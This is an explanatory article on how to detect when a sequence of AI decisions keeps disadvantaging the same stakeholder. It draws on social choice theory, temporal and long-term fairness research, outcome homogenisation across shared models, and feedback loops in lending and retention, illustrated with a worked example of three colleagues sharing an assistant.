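# Detecting When a Long Run of AI Trade-offs Keeps Sacrificing the Same Stakeholder

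## What it means for one stakeholder always to lose

An AI system that serves several people often cannot satisfy all of them. When it schedules a meeting, someone may have to start early, and when it divides a week's work, someone may get the tasks nobody wanted. Systematic sacrifice is a pattern in which these losses keep falling on the same person, more often than chance explains or any legitimate priority justifies. The pattern is hard to detect because each decision may be reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time can approve them all without noticing it.

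The question of what it means for one stakeholder always to lose belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining people's conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compare a deployed AI system to a voting procedure, with the affected people as voters and the system's possible outputs as candidates. They ask whether any person or group is "systematically disregarded over a longer time frame". They discuss this in a few paragraphs and refer readers to research on temporal fairness, which studies how to balance interests over a sequence of decisions.

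### Forty clashes among three colleagues

Ana, Ben and Carla work in one team and share an AI assistant that keeps their joint calendar and assigns tasks. They hold the same rank, and their employer has not told the assistant whose wishes come first. Over several months the assistant settles 40 clashes over meeting times and workload. In each clash only two of the three can have what they want, so exactly one loses. By the end Ana has lost 9 times, Ben 9 times and Carla 22 times.

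Five of the 40 entries might look like this:

| Clash | What was at stake | Loser | Reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Planning call at 8:30 or 10:00 | Carla | Ana and Ben both preferred 8:30 |
| 11 | Repairing the invoicing tool on a Friday afternoon | Carla | Carla wrote the tool and would finish soonest |
| 17 | Client review on Tuesday or Thursday | Ana | The client could come only on Thursday |
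| 26 | Covering the support inbox in a holiday week | Carla | Ana and Ben had already booked travel |
| 34 | Finding a new slot for a meeting that overran | Carla | Carla's calendar had the only entry that could move |

A manager who read any one of these lines would probably agree with it. Spot checks would not help much either. In a random sample of five of the 40 decisions, Carla would on average have lost between two and three, compared with between one and two under an even split. A difference of one is too small to worry anyone. Only the full count shows that Carla has lost more often than the other two combined.

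Even if each of the 40 decisions was right on its own, it doesn't follow that the total is right and Carla was merely unlucky, because a run of decisions contains options that no single decision contains. In clash 3, the call is either at 8:30 or at 10:00, and two votes beat one. Over ten such calls, the team could alternate or hold every third one at 10:00, but a reviewer who looks only at clash 3 won't see those options. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) make the general point in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that when preferences conflict, any one decision suits only some of the people involved, but later decisions can make up for it. Their example, adapted from work on perpetual voting (voting rules for groups that decide repeatedly), is an assistant that repeatedly books restaurants for the same five friends, where no single restaurant pleases everyone but a year of bookings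 might.

### The basic terms

A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they can tell the AI system what to do. Bachmann and colleagues use the word just as broadly, including the public at large where a system affects it. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, describe software that picks the day's background music for a shared workplace. If the software chooses what people enjoy most on average, it can "chronically expose some users to music they dislike".

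A *principal* is a stakeholder on whose behalf the system acts and whose instructions count. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, similarly separates principals from people whose interests Claude should weigh without taking instructions from them. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other party to the conversation is not, though Claude should still be honest and considerate towards both. Ana, Ben and Carla are all principals of their assistant, while the client in clash 17 is only a stakeholder.

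A *conflict* is a decision in which no available option satisfies every stakeholder. Each conflict in the example has only one loser, to keep the arithmetic simple. Real conflicts can have several losers, and Bachmann and colleagues allow for tasks so constrained that the system cannot give any stakeholder their first choice.

A *loss* is how far a decision falls short of what a stakeholder wanted. The simplest score is 1 if the stakeholder did not approve the outcome and 0 if they did. This is crude, since it treats a start 90 minutes too early the same as a holiday week spent answering support mail, but it is enough to begin counting losses.

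The *loss record* is the running account of who lost each decision, and by how much. Write ℓᵢ(t) for the loss of stakeholder i in decision t. The total after T decisions is then

Lᵢ(T) = ℓᵢ(1) + ℓᵢ(2) + … + ℓᵢ(T).

For Carla, L(40) = 22, or 55 percent of all clashes. For Ana and Ben it is 9, or 22.5 percent each.

A record of who lost each trade-off has to include the stakeholders' preferences. Bachmann and colleagues write an AI system as a function f that takes a case X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders and returns an outcome Y. Over time, each of these becomes a sequence. If an operator stores only the cases and outcomes, nobody can later reconstruct who lost. Even a record with all the stated preferences leaves out stakeholders who never state one, because the formula has no entry for them. If Ben's clients regularly had to take calls at seven in the morning so that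 Ana, Ben and Carla could keep their afternoons free, a record covering only the three colleagues would not include the burden on the clients.

### Three conditions

A lopsided total is a reason to look further. It becomes systematic sacrifice when three conditions hold together.

The first is persistence, which means that the stakeholder keeps losing. Suppose Carla stood in for an absent colleague during the first 25 clashes and lost 20 of them, then lost only 2 of the remaining 15. She has still lost 22 in total, but whatever caused this has stopped, and the right response is perhaps an apology or a few days off. The order of the losses therefore matters as well as their number, as does the length of any dry spell, an unbroken run of decisions that one stakeholder loses. Checking at the wrong moment can also mislead. Klassen and colleagues mention a robot that delivers goods to a group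 of people in rounds. Halfway through a round, some people have received nothing and seem to have been ignored, so it may be fairer to score the robot only when a round is complete.

The second condition is excess over chance. If the assistant drew lots for every clash, each colleague would expect to lose 40 ÷ 3, or about 13, but the draws would seldom come out even. Short records are especially treacherous. With three people and a fair draw each time, somebody loses at least four of the first six clashes about 30 percent of the time. Over all 40 clashes, somebody loses 22 or more in only about one run out of 86. Carla's total is therefore hard to put down to luck, whereas the same complaint after a week and a half would have been easy to dismiss, and rightly. (An even split is itself an assumption about what the three of them deserve, and it may be the wrong one.)

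The third condition is that no legitimate reason accounts for the excess. If Carla had agreed in January to take the awkward slots in exchange for Fridays off, her 22 losses would be an expected result of that agreement. Bachmann and colleagues include this condition in their example of a chatbot that helps secondary-school students find university courses. The chatbot can fairly omit a university from an answer about video games if the university teaches nothing relevant, but they count repeatedly omitting one that offers suitable programmes as a violation of temporal fairness.

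This last condition is harder to apply than the other two, which need only a record and some arithmetic. Someone has to judge which priorities are legitimate, and reasonable people will differ. It is also easy to mistake reasons for individual decisions for a justification of the whole pattern. That Carla wrote the invoicing tool is a good reason for the outcome of clash 11, but even 22 reasons of that kind don't justify her carrying 55 percent of the team's losses. The excess needs its own justification, which the people affected could recognise as a rule about the whole run, such as seniority, an agreed exchange, a contract or greater need.

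### How this differs from ordinary fairness testing

Most fairness testing compares groups of different people. An auditor of a hiring or lending system takes many applicants, most of whom appear once, sorts them by a trait such as sex or ethnicity, and compares how often each group received the good outcome. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a work on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, explains that such a comparison needs many cases. If a company has considered three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from group A and two from group B, the hiring rates differ by one third, but six candidates are far too few to support a conclusion. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that a single snapshot can miss unfairness that appears only over an extended period. Even a comparison over time hides individual losses if the auditor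 averages over groups. If an employer runs the assistant in a hundred teams, men and women might lose equally often overall while every team has one person who keeps losing, as Carla does. If half of those people were men and half women, the group test would report no gap. Ana, Ben and Carla are the same three people in every decision, so losses can accumulate on one of them. Because they keep returning, the assistant can still make up for a person's losses in later decisions, whereas a bank cannot make up for rejecting one applicant by approving the next.

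### Where such assistants are in use

By 2026 assistants with several principals had become a commercial product, mostly for use at work. In June Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a version of Claude that joins Slack, a workplace messaging service, as a member of the team. Each channel has one Claude, which works with everyone there and remembers what it learns. According to Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, anyone in the channel can steer it or take over a task that a colleague began. Administrators can see a log of what Claude did and who requested it. This log provides about half of a loss record, but what everyone else in the channel wanted would have to come from the messages.

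Microsoft has a similar feature in public preview that lets users add its Copilot assistant to a group chat in Teams. One of the suggested prompts is very close to Carla's situation. It has Copilot draw up the week's agenda and "assign items to each team member based on their roles and responsibilities". Only people with a Copilot licence can prompt it, though the others in the chat can read its answers. A colleague without a licence could therefore be assigned work by an assistant they can't instruct, which would make them a stakeholder but not a principal.

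Group chats for private users have fared worse. Microsoft launched one for up to 32 people, in which Copilot would tally votes and split tasks (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI followed within weeks (OpenAI, *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). Both companies withdrew the feature in the summer of 2026.

Much more often, a business builds a product on a language model and members of the public use it, so every conversation has two principals, whom Anthropic calls the operator and the user. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators somewhat more trust than users, but says that this order is not strict and that operators cannot override certain things users are entitled to. When a user often loses to an operator, the losses may therefore reflect the intended priority or go beyond it, and you can't tell which from the number of losses alone.

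### The parts of detection

Finding out whether Carla's 22 losses amount to systematic sacrifice takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. Understand how the pattern can arise. A decision rule may produce a permanent loser simply by repeating itself, or a first loss may make the next one more likely.
2. Score the losses and add them up, which means deciding whether a ruined holiday counts for more than an early call and whether an old loss fades.
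3. Set a fair-share benchmark, the number or share of favourable decisions that each person could reasonably claim over the sequence.
4. Test the record against that benchmark. Since a manager will want to look at the record every week, the test should be anytime-valid, meaning that frequent checking does not push up the rate of false alarms.
5. Look for the cause and ask whether it is legitimate. One method is swap replay: run a past decision again with Carla's and Ben's names exchanged and see whether the loss follows the person or the facts. The cause may be one that nobody chose. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, whose benchmark Muses-Bench tests assistants with several users, suspect that models may favour whoever words a request most assertively.
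6. Correct the pattern, for instance with a decision rule that takes past losses into account, and keep watching the record afterwards.

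## How repeating one decision rule creates a permanent loser

A decision rule can produce a permanent loser without anyone intending it. A memoryless rule, one that ignores who lost earlier decisions, will do this if the people it serves keep wanting much the same things. Each new case then resembles the last, and so does the result. The mechanisms below work even if losing doesn't change anyone, although in practice a loss can also weaken a person's next claim.

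### Majority choice

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) describes a group that votes on a long series of decisions and always adopts the option with the most supporters. If the same 51 percent agree every time, they win every decision and the other 49 percent have no influence.

The majority doesn't have to be solid. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on a series of either-or questions, such as an early or a late start, and each of them favours either side equally often. Carla's preferences are independent of the others', but Ana and Ben agree with probability a. Carla stands alone with probability a/2, because Ana and Ben must agree and Carla must then take the other side. Ana or Ben stands alone whenever the two of them disagree, which has probability 1 − a. Carla's share of the losses is therefore

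(a/2) ÷ (a/2 + 1 − a) = a ÷ (2 − a).

This comes to one third if Ana and Ben agree half the time, as strangers might, and two thirds if they agree 80 percent of the time. Carla's actual 55 percent requires them to agree only 71 percent of the time, which two parents with children at the same school could easily do.

Automated decisions can have the same flaw. In virtual democracy, developers train a model of each person's preferences and let the models vote, so that a group can settle far more questions than its members have time to vote on. Chandak and colleagues note that critics have faulted such systems for giving majorities too much weight.

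### The largest total benefit

Instead of following the majority, an assistant could estimate how much each outcome matters to each person and choose the outcome with the largest total. This helps a minority with strong feelings, but a person whose gains are always slightly smaller does as badly as under majority choice. Suppose Ana and Ben each gain 10 points when they get what they want, Carla gains 9, and only two of the three can get what they want each time. The total is 20 if Carla loses and 19 if Ana or Ben does, so the assistant decides against Carla every time.

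| Points over 40 clashes | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total in each clash | 400 | 400 | 0 | 800 |
| Taking turns (13, 13 and 14 losses) | 270 | 270 | 234 | 774 |

Taking turns would reduce the team's 800 points by 26, or about 3 percent, and avoiding that loss leaves Carla with nothing.

Real gains vary from one clash to the next, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If each person's gain follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, equal to Carla's disadvantage, Carla still loses about 63 percent of the clashes. The disadvantage also may not be real, because if the assistant infers the points from what people write, someone who would "slightly prefer" Thursday will keep scoring below a colleague who calls everything essential.

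Lim, Neoh and Teh (2025) observe in *Fairness in Repeated Matching* that machine learning developers have mostly optimised overall figures such as accuracy or click-through rates, which are easy to measure and fit an organisation's goals. They argue that a system that hands out resources repeatedly must also ensure that nobody is persistently disadvantaged.

### Ties that always fall the same way

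When two options score the same, programmers often let the order of a list decide between them. Suppose the assistant stores the three names alphabetically and satisfies the first two people whenever there is a tie. Carla then loses every tie. If 13 of the 40 clashes are ties and the losses in the other 27 are split evenly, Carla loses 13 + 9 = 22 times, and Ana and Ben lose 9 times each. These are the totals in the example, and alphabetical tie-breaking is the only bias against Carla needed to produce them.

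The order of the options in a prompt can similarly sway a language model's answer. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) controlled for this in *Monocultural Biases*, which tested how models choose between two job applicants. They ran each comparison 20 times, listing the applicant they were studying first in half the runs and second in the other half. An assistant that always lists its users in the same order doesn't have this safeguard.

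### A small bias across many stages

A slight bias does little damage across a series of separate clashes. If Carla's chance of losing rose from 33 to 36 percent, she would expect about one extra loss in 40 clashes. A slight bias matters much more when the decisions are stages a person must pass in sequence, because its effects multiply. If a woman's chance of promotion at each of seven steps is 90 percent of a man's, her chance of reaching the top is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of his. If half the intake were women, women would make up about 32 percent of those who reach the top.

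Martell, Lane and Emrich demonstrated this in 1996 with a computer simulation of a company with eight levels. They began with equal numbers of men and women, promoted the employees with the best performance scores, and gave men a small, constant advantage in the scores. When sex accounted for 5 percent of the variation in scores, women ended up with 29 percent of the top-level posts. When it accounted for only 1 percent, they held 35 percent. One percent of the variation is a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in a single round of promotions because a randomly chosen woman would still outscore a randomly chosen man 44 percent of the time.

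Later simulations support the mechanism but show that a small bias grows into a large one only under particular conditions. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared companies of three sizes and found that women tended to do better in the upper levels of small ones, partly because employees there go through fewer competitions on the way up. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result takes decades of normal promotion cycles to appear. The result also depends on a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings within each sex, and employees who leave at random at a low, steady rate. The effect shrank when departures depended more on performance. An AI system that screens cases in several stages may still meet these conditions more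 readily than a company's managers do, since it can apply an identical bias every time and make decades' worth of decisions in a few days.

### Equal shares in every round

A rule can treat everyone equally in each round and still leave one person far behind if people need things at different times. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies users who pool a resource such as computing capacity. In its example, three users each contribute one unit per round. The units are divided by static max–min fairness, a rule that makes the smallest share in each round as large as possible without giving anyone more than they ask for.

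| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total wanted | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | wants 2, gets 1.5 | wants 2, gets 1.5 | wants 2, gets 1 | 6 | 4 |
| User 2 | wants 2, gets 1.5 | wants 2, gets 1.5 | wants 2, gets 1 | 6 | 4 |
| User 3 | wants 0, gets 0 | wants 0, gets 0 | wants 6, gets 1 | 6 | 1 |

User 3 needs nothing in the first two rounds, so the other two users split all three units each round. In round 3, everyone wants more than one unit and everyone gets exactly one. The round 3 split is equal, but users 1 and 2 finish with four times as much as user 3, who wanted just as much overall and had lent them two units.

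This rule passes the standard tests. It wastes nothing, no user can gain by misstating a demand, and no user does worse than by staying out of the pool. But user 3's case shows that the last guarantee doesn't ensure that every user benefits from pooling. Outside the pool, user 3 would have had the same one unit in round 3, while users 1 and 2 would have had three each over the three rounds. Pooling therefore produced a gain of two units, all of which went to users 1 and 2. If the rule had tracked the loans, it could have given user 3 all three units in round 3, and each user would have finished with three. Under this rule, the gap between users can grow in proportion to their number.

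The same thing happens in an office if Carla helps Ana and Ben during two quiet weeks, and the assistant then divides the available help equally among all three during Carla's own busy week.

### Why fair parts need not make a fair whole

The trouble is not confined to these rules. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that procedures which are each fair on their own can be unfair in combination. Their main standard is individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances. For a given task, a number D(u, v) between 0 and 1 measures how much persons u and v differ in ways that matter to that task. The procedure is fair if their chances of a good outcome, pᵤ and pᵥ, never differ by more than that:

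|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v).

Their first theorem concerns tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement, and both a recruiter and a seller of household goods want it. Two visitors, u and v, are equally suited to the job, so the recruiter bids for each with probability 0.5. The seller has good reason to think u is more likely to buy, so it bids for u with probability 0.8 and for v with probability 0.2. If the seller wins whenever both bid, u sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and v sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure, but v is four times as likely as u to see the job advertisement.

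Changing who wins the ties does not solve this in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks where people differ in relevant ways, some fair procedures become unfair when combined, however ties are broken. The theorem does not mean that every combination fails, but they cite studies of online advertising that observed the effect in practice. In Carla's team, the support rota could have the same effect as the household goods. If support work fairly goes to the person who knows the product best, and the assistant then fairly shares out the interesting projects among whoever is free, Carla will seldom be free to get one.

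The second theorem is about people who get several tries and need only one success, such as students applying to college. Take two students whose qualifications differ by 0.1, and let every college admit one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.2, which the standard allows. If both apply to the same four colleges, and each college decides independently, their chances of at least one offer are 76 and 59 percent. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 17, although every college was fair. With 20 colleges it would shrink to about one point, because both students would almost certainly get an offer.

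Dwork and Ilvento also show that seemingly unfair parts can combine into a fair system, so checking the parts separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

### One model in many places

The comforting result for 20 colleges depends on their deciding independently. If all 20 used the same model with the same settings, the first refusal would predict the other 19. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses this worry in lending and hiring, where a low rating from one shared algorithm could shut an applicant out of the whole market. Applying one rule in many places then has much the same effect as applying it repeatedly over time.

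Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the result outcome homogenisation and propose a way to measure it. Let f₁ to fₖ be the failure rates of k decision-makers, meaning the share of people for whom each one produces a bad outcome. If failures were independent, the share of people who fail everywhere would be the product of these rates. The measure compares the observed share with that product:

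H = (share of people who fail everywhere) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ).

Suppose five employers each reject 60 percent of applicants. If they decide independently, 7.8 percent of applicants (0.6⁵) will get no interview. H is the actual percentage who get no interview divided by this baseline, so if the actual percentage is 30, H is about 3.9. If all five employers use one model and make identical decisions, 60 percent get no interview and H is 7.7. An H of 1 means that applicants are rejected everywhere no more often than they would be if the decisions were independent.

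A high H does not prove unfairness, because the formula also counts agreement that is justified. Someone who applies to practise law without having passed the bar exam will be rejected everywhere, and should be. As with Carla's losses, someone still has to judge the reasons for the rejections.

To test whether sharing training data raises H, Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a person had a job and whether they had health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, and in others, each learned from separate records of the same kind. Sharing generally raised H but barely changed error rates, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. H was also higher when measured for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. The evidence on sharing foundation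 models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, was mixed. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than those built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using several of them may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may give applicants less varied decisions.

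They then had 20 models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent got none. That is still much better than if every firm used the same model, which would exclude the same 75 percent everywhere. Some of the 20 percent were probably poor candidates for the job, so not all of this exclusion is a fault.

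Kim and colleagues also found that when each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model. This was because the favoured few had several offers to choose from. But the average leaves out everyone without a job. For people looking for work, sending more applications helped much less under a shared model. With random rankings, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who sent a single application, but with one shared model only about twice as likely.

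In a September 2026 study, Bone and colleagues examined where the agreement comes from. They tested ten models from ten developers, each in its raw form and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In each test, a model chose between two invented applicants for the same job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If an independent coin toss had decided whether each model fell below half for an applicant, about 1 percent of applicants would have been excluded. The raw models excluded 5.6 percent and the post-trained ones 17.3 percent.

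Most of this rise seems to have a legitimate cause, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed on who was better suited. The effect of age is harder to justify, as eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. The exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5 percent for those aged 22 to 35 with otherwise identical profiles. The profiles were short and synthetic and the models fairly small, so the exact rates may not apply to real recruitment.

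Someone could find the pattern in Carla's case by reading one office's log. But a job applicant's rejections are spread over dozens of employers, each of which sees only its own, so nobody has a record showing that the same person keeps losing.

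## When losing once makes losing again more likely

A person can also become a permanent loser because losing changes their position. An applicant who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, and that record may decide the next application. Researchers in long-term fairness study these feedback loops, in which a decision changes a person's state and the next decision depends on the new state.

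### The loop step by step

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620, and two people apply.

1. State: one applicant has a score of 640 and the other has 600.
2. Decision: the bank approves the first applicant and refuses the second.
3. Outcome: the borrower has a 90 percent chance of repaying. Repaying adds 75 points to the score and defaulting takes off 150.
4. New state: the borrower's score changes by 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points on average, which brings it to about 693. The other applicant still has 600.

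The gap has grown from 40 points to about 93, and the next round starts with that larger gap. The second applicant might also have repaid, but nobody will find out because that applicant didn't get a loan.

The Pólya urn, one of the frameworks described in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, is the simplest model of such a loop. An urn holds three balls, marked Ana, Ben and Carla. The ball drawn in each clash decides who loses, then goes back with a new ball of the same name. Each colleague starts with a one in three chance of losing. If Carla loses the first clash, her chance of losing the next is two in four, and if she loses that one too, it becomes three in five. Over 40 clashes, one of the three loses 22 or more in 66 percent of runs, compared with about 1 percent when every draw is independent. The urn starts with no bias against Carla, so a result like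 hers could come from bad luck in the first few clashes.

The survey reports that Ensign and colleagues used this model to explain a problem with predictive policing. Software sends more officers to an area with many recorded crimes, the officers record more crimes there, and the software then sends still more officers.

### Why a fair-looking rule can harm the group it protects

Much of this research goes back to Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), who showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness rules can hurt the people they are meant to help. Their model follows a bank and two groups of applicants through one pass of the loop. For the disadvantaged group, let π(x) be the share of members with score x, τ(x) the proportion of those members whom the bank approves, and Δ(x) the average change in score that a loan brings them. The group's average score then changes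 by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x.

A positive result means improvement, zero means stagnation and a negative result means decline.

The point values in the example above come from their simulation. Under these values, a borrower who repays with probability ρ gains 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150 points on average, so a loan helps only if ρ is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank makes money only when ρ is above 80 percent. A bank that maximises profit will therefore stop lending before its loans begin to do harm.

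Now suppose a regulator requires the bank to approve the same share of each group, a rule known as demographic parity. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 members of the disadvantaged group have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance and 60 have a 40 percent chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Loans per 100 members | Average change in the group's score | Outcome |
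|---|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable) | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40 | +12 | Improvement |
| 60 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 70 | −6 | Decline |

If the other group is much larger and 70 percent of its members are profitable customers, the cheapest way for the bank to equalize approval rates is to approve 70 percent of the smaller group as well. Thirty of those 70 loans go to people who will probably default, which leaves the smaller group worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

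An alternative rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that it too can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In some populations it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also tests its model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and simply maximizing profit did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules caused a decline, because the bank lent less to everyone.

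Both fairness rules can still help the disadvantaged group, and they are more likely to do so if the bank underestimates how many of its members would repay. The results also depend on the assumption that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. If a refusal lowered the score by 50 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44 percent chance of repaying, and many of the seemingly harmful loans would become worthwhile.

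Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used that 50-point penalty to ask when a fairer policy ends up better for both sides. They simulated 500,000 applicants and tried 200 policies, each giving a different weight to fairness, defined as a low rejection rate for the worse-off group. They judged each policy on the population its own decisions had produced. For every weight below about 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, some fairer policy would have been at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants had dropped from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants had not moved. When repaying added 37.5 points instead of 75, the 0.19 threshold fell to 0.09. The case for lending more therefore depends heavily on how much a successful loan improves the borrower's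 prospects.

### When badly served people leave

Some people respond to losing by giving up on the system. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what this does to a service that retrains on data from its remaining users. If group k has nₖ(t) users in round t, its expected size in the next round is

nₖ(t + 1) = nₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

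Here Rₖ is the group's average loss, such as its error rate, ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who keep using the system when loss is at that level, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups every month, and everyone who meets an error leaves. If 10 percent of users in the first group and 20 percent in the second meet an error each month, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. Each group then has 1,000 errors a month. An operator who counts errors would see no difference between the groups, because the one with twice the error rate has half as many users.

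Retraining makes this worse because most machine learning methods minimise the average loss over all users, so a smaller group has less influence on the next model. For example, a building might set one temperature for everyone by minimising the total distance from what people want. If half want 19 degrees and half want 23, any temperature in between gives the same total, so 21 is a possible compromise. But if one person who wants 23 leaves, the best setting becomes 19. More people who want 23 then leave, and the temperature stays at 19. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that with this way of measuring loss, no pattern of user retention makes the compromise stable.

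In one of their simulations, two groups began at equal size, and the model had similar, high accuracy for both. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less data, the model shifted towards the other, and after 500 rounds the group with less data supplied almost none of it. A training method that gives extra weight to the users with the highest losses prevented this and kept accuracy at about 80 percent.

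The researchers also had a thousand online workers copy out tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English, with the help of an autocomplete system. The workers then rated the system and reported whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the alternative training method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70 to 85 percent. No one left a service during the study; the researchers simulated departures by feeding the workers' answers into their model.

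Why people leave also matters. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes services that people keep using if the system classifies them correctly, such as speaker recognition, from services they keep using only if they are approved, such as lending. Even a perfectly accurate lender can therefore drive a group away, because the applicants it correctly rejects leave too.

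### What counts as fair in the long run

Once decisions change people, equal treatment in each round is no longer enough, and researchers have proposed several definitions to replace it. The first four below come from the survey. The last comes from *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for checking systems that people use repeatedly.

| Definition | Requirement |
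|---|---|
| Return parity | Groups can expect nearly the same total benefit over the whole run |
| Long-term benefit rate | Total good decisions divided by total qualified people is the same for each group |
| Equal improvability | Among rejected people, the same share of each group could qualify with a limited effort |
| Tier balancing | After a set number of decisions, the hidden causes of qualification no longer depend on group |
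| Equal impact | Comparable people get the same long-run average result, wherever they started |

Averaging approval rates over time can lead to the opposite verdict from the long-term benefit rate. Suppose each of two groups has 10 qualified applicants in January and 100 in February. A bank approves 90 percent of group A in January and 10 percent in February, and reverses those rates for group B. Averaged over the two months, both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent. But the bank approved 19 of the 110 people in group A and 91 of the 110 in group B. The long-term benefit rate shows the gap because it adds up the people before dividing.

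Equal impact comes closest to Carla's problem, since it applies to individuals. Nazarov and colleagues contrast it with equal treatment, which concerns a single pass round the loop. If yᵢ(j) is person i's result in round j, equal impact requires that

(yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)) ÷ (k + 1)

approaches the same number for every comparable person as k grows, and that this number doesn't depend on the starting conditions. Early losses must therefore wash out. One way to guarantee this is to show that two copies of the system, begun in different states, move closer together on average at every step. The Pólya urn fails the requirement. Each colleague's share of the losses does settle down, but at a level that the early draws largely determine.

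### Enforcing it

An operator who wants to limit long-term harm needs to know how a new decision rule would affect people, but usually has data only on the old one. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by reweighting past cases. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 50 percent of the time and the new one would approve them 80 percent of the time, each past approval of such an applicant counts 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times. The paper's algorithm, ELF, trains a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the other part to test whether the group would do at least as well as before. If it can't establish this with the required confidence, it returns no model.

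ELF was tested on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, to predict who would find a full-time job. In 500 trials, methods that enforced ordinary one-time fairness criteria always failed the long-term requirement for Black youth and often failed it for white youth. ELF never returned a model that failed it for either group. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for the other methods, and it needed about 4,000 records to return a model in 91 percent of trials. An assistant that has settled 40 clashes has far less data than that. The guarantee also holds only if the world hasn't changed since the operator collected the records, which is hard to count on when the effects take years to appear.

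*Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) keeps the decision rule unchanged and helps the people it rejects, for example through training courses. The method plans this help over several rounds within a fixed budget. Gumucio and Zhang prove that spreading the help out is never worse than saving it all for the last round, if more help always does some good but with diminishing returns. In their experiments, repeating advice designed for a single decision could make unfairness build up over time.

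### How much of the evidence is simulated

Nearly all of these studies combine real data with an invented future.

| Study | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates | How loans change scores |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Ratings from 1,000 people | Departures and retraining over time |
| Weber and colleagues | Foster-care records | The long-term impact, and part of the employment data |
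| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment rates | Individual applicants and how their scores change |

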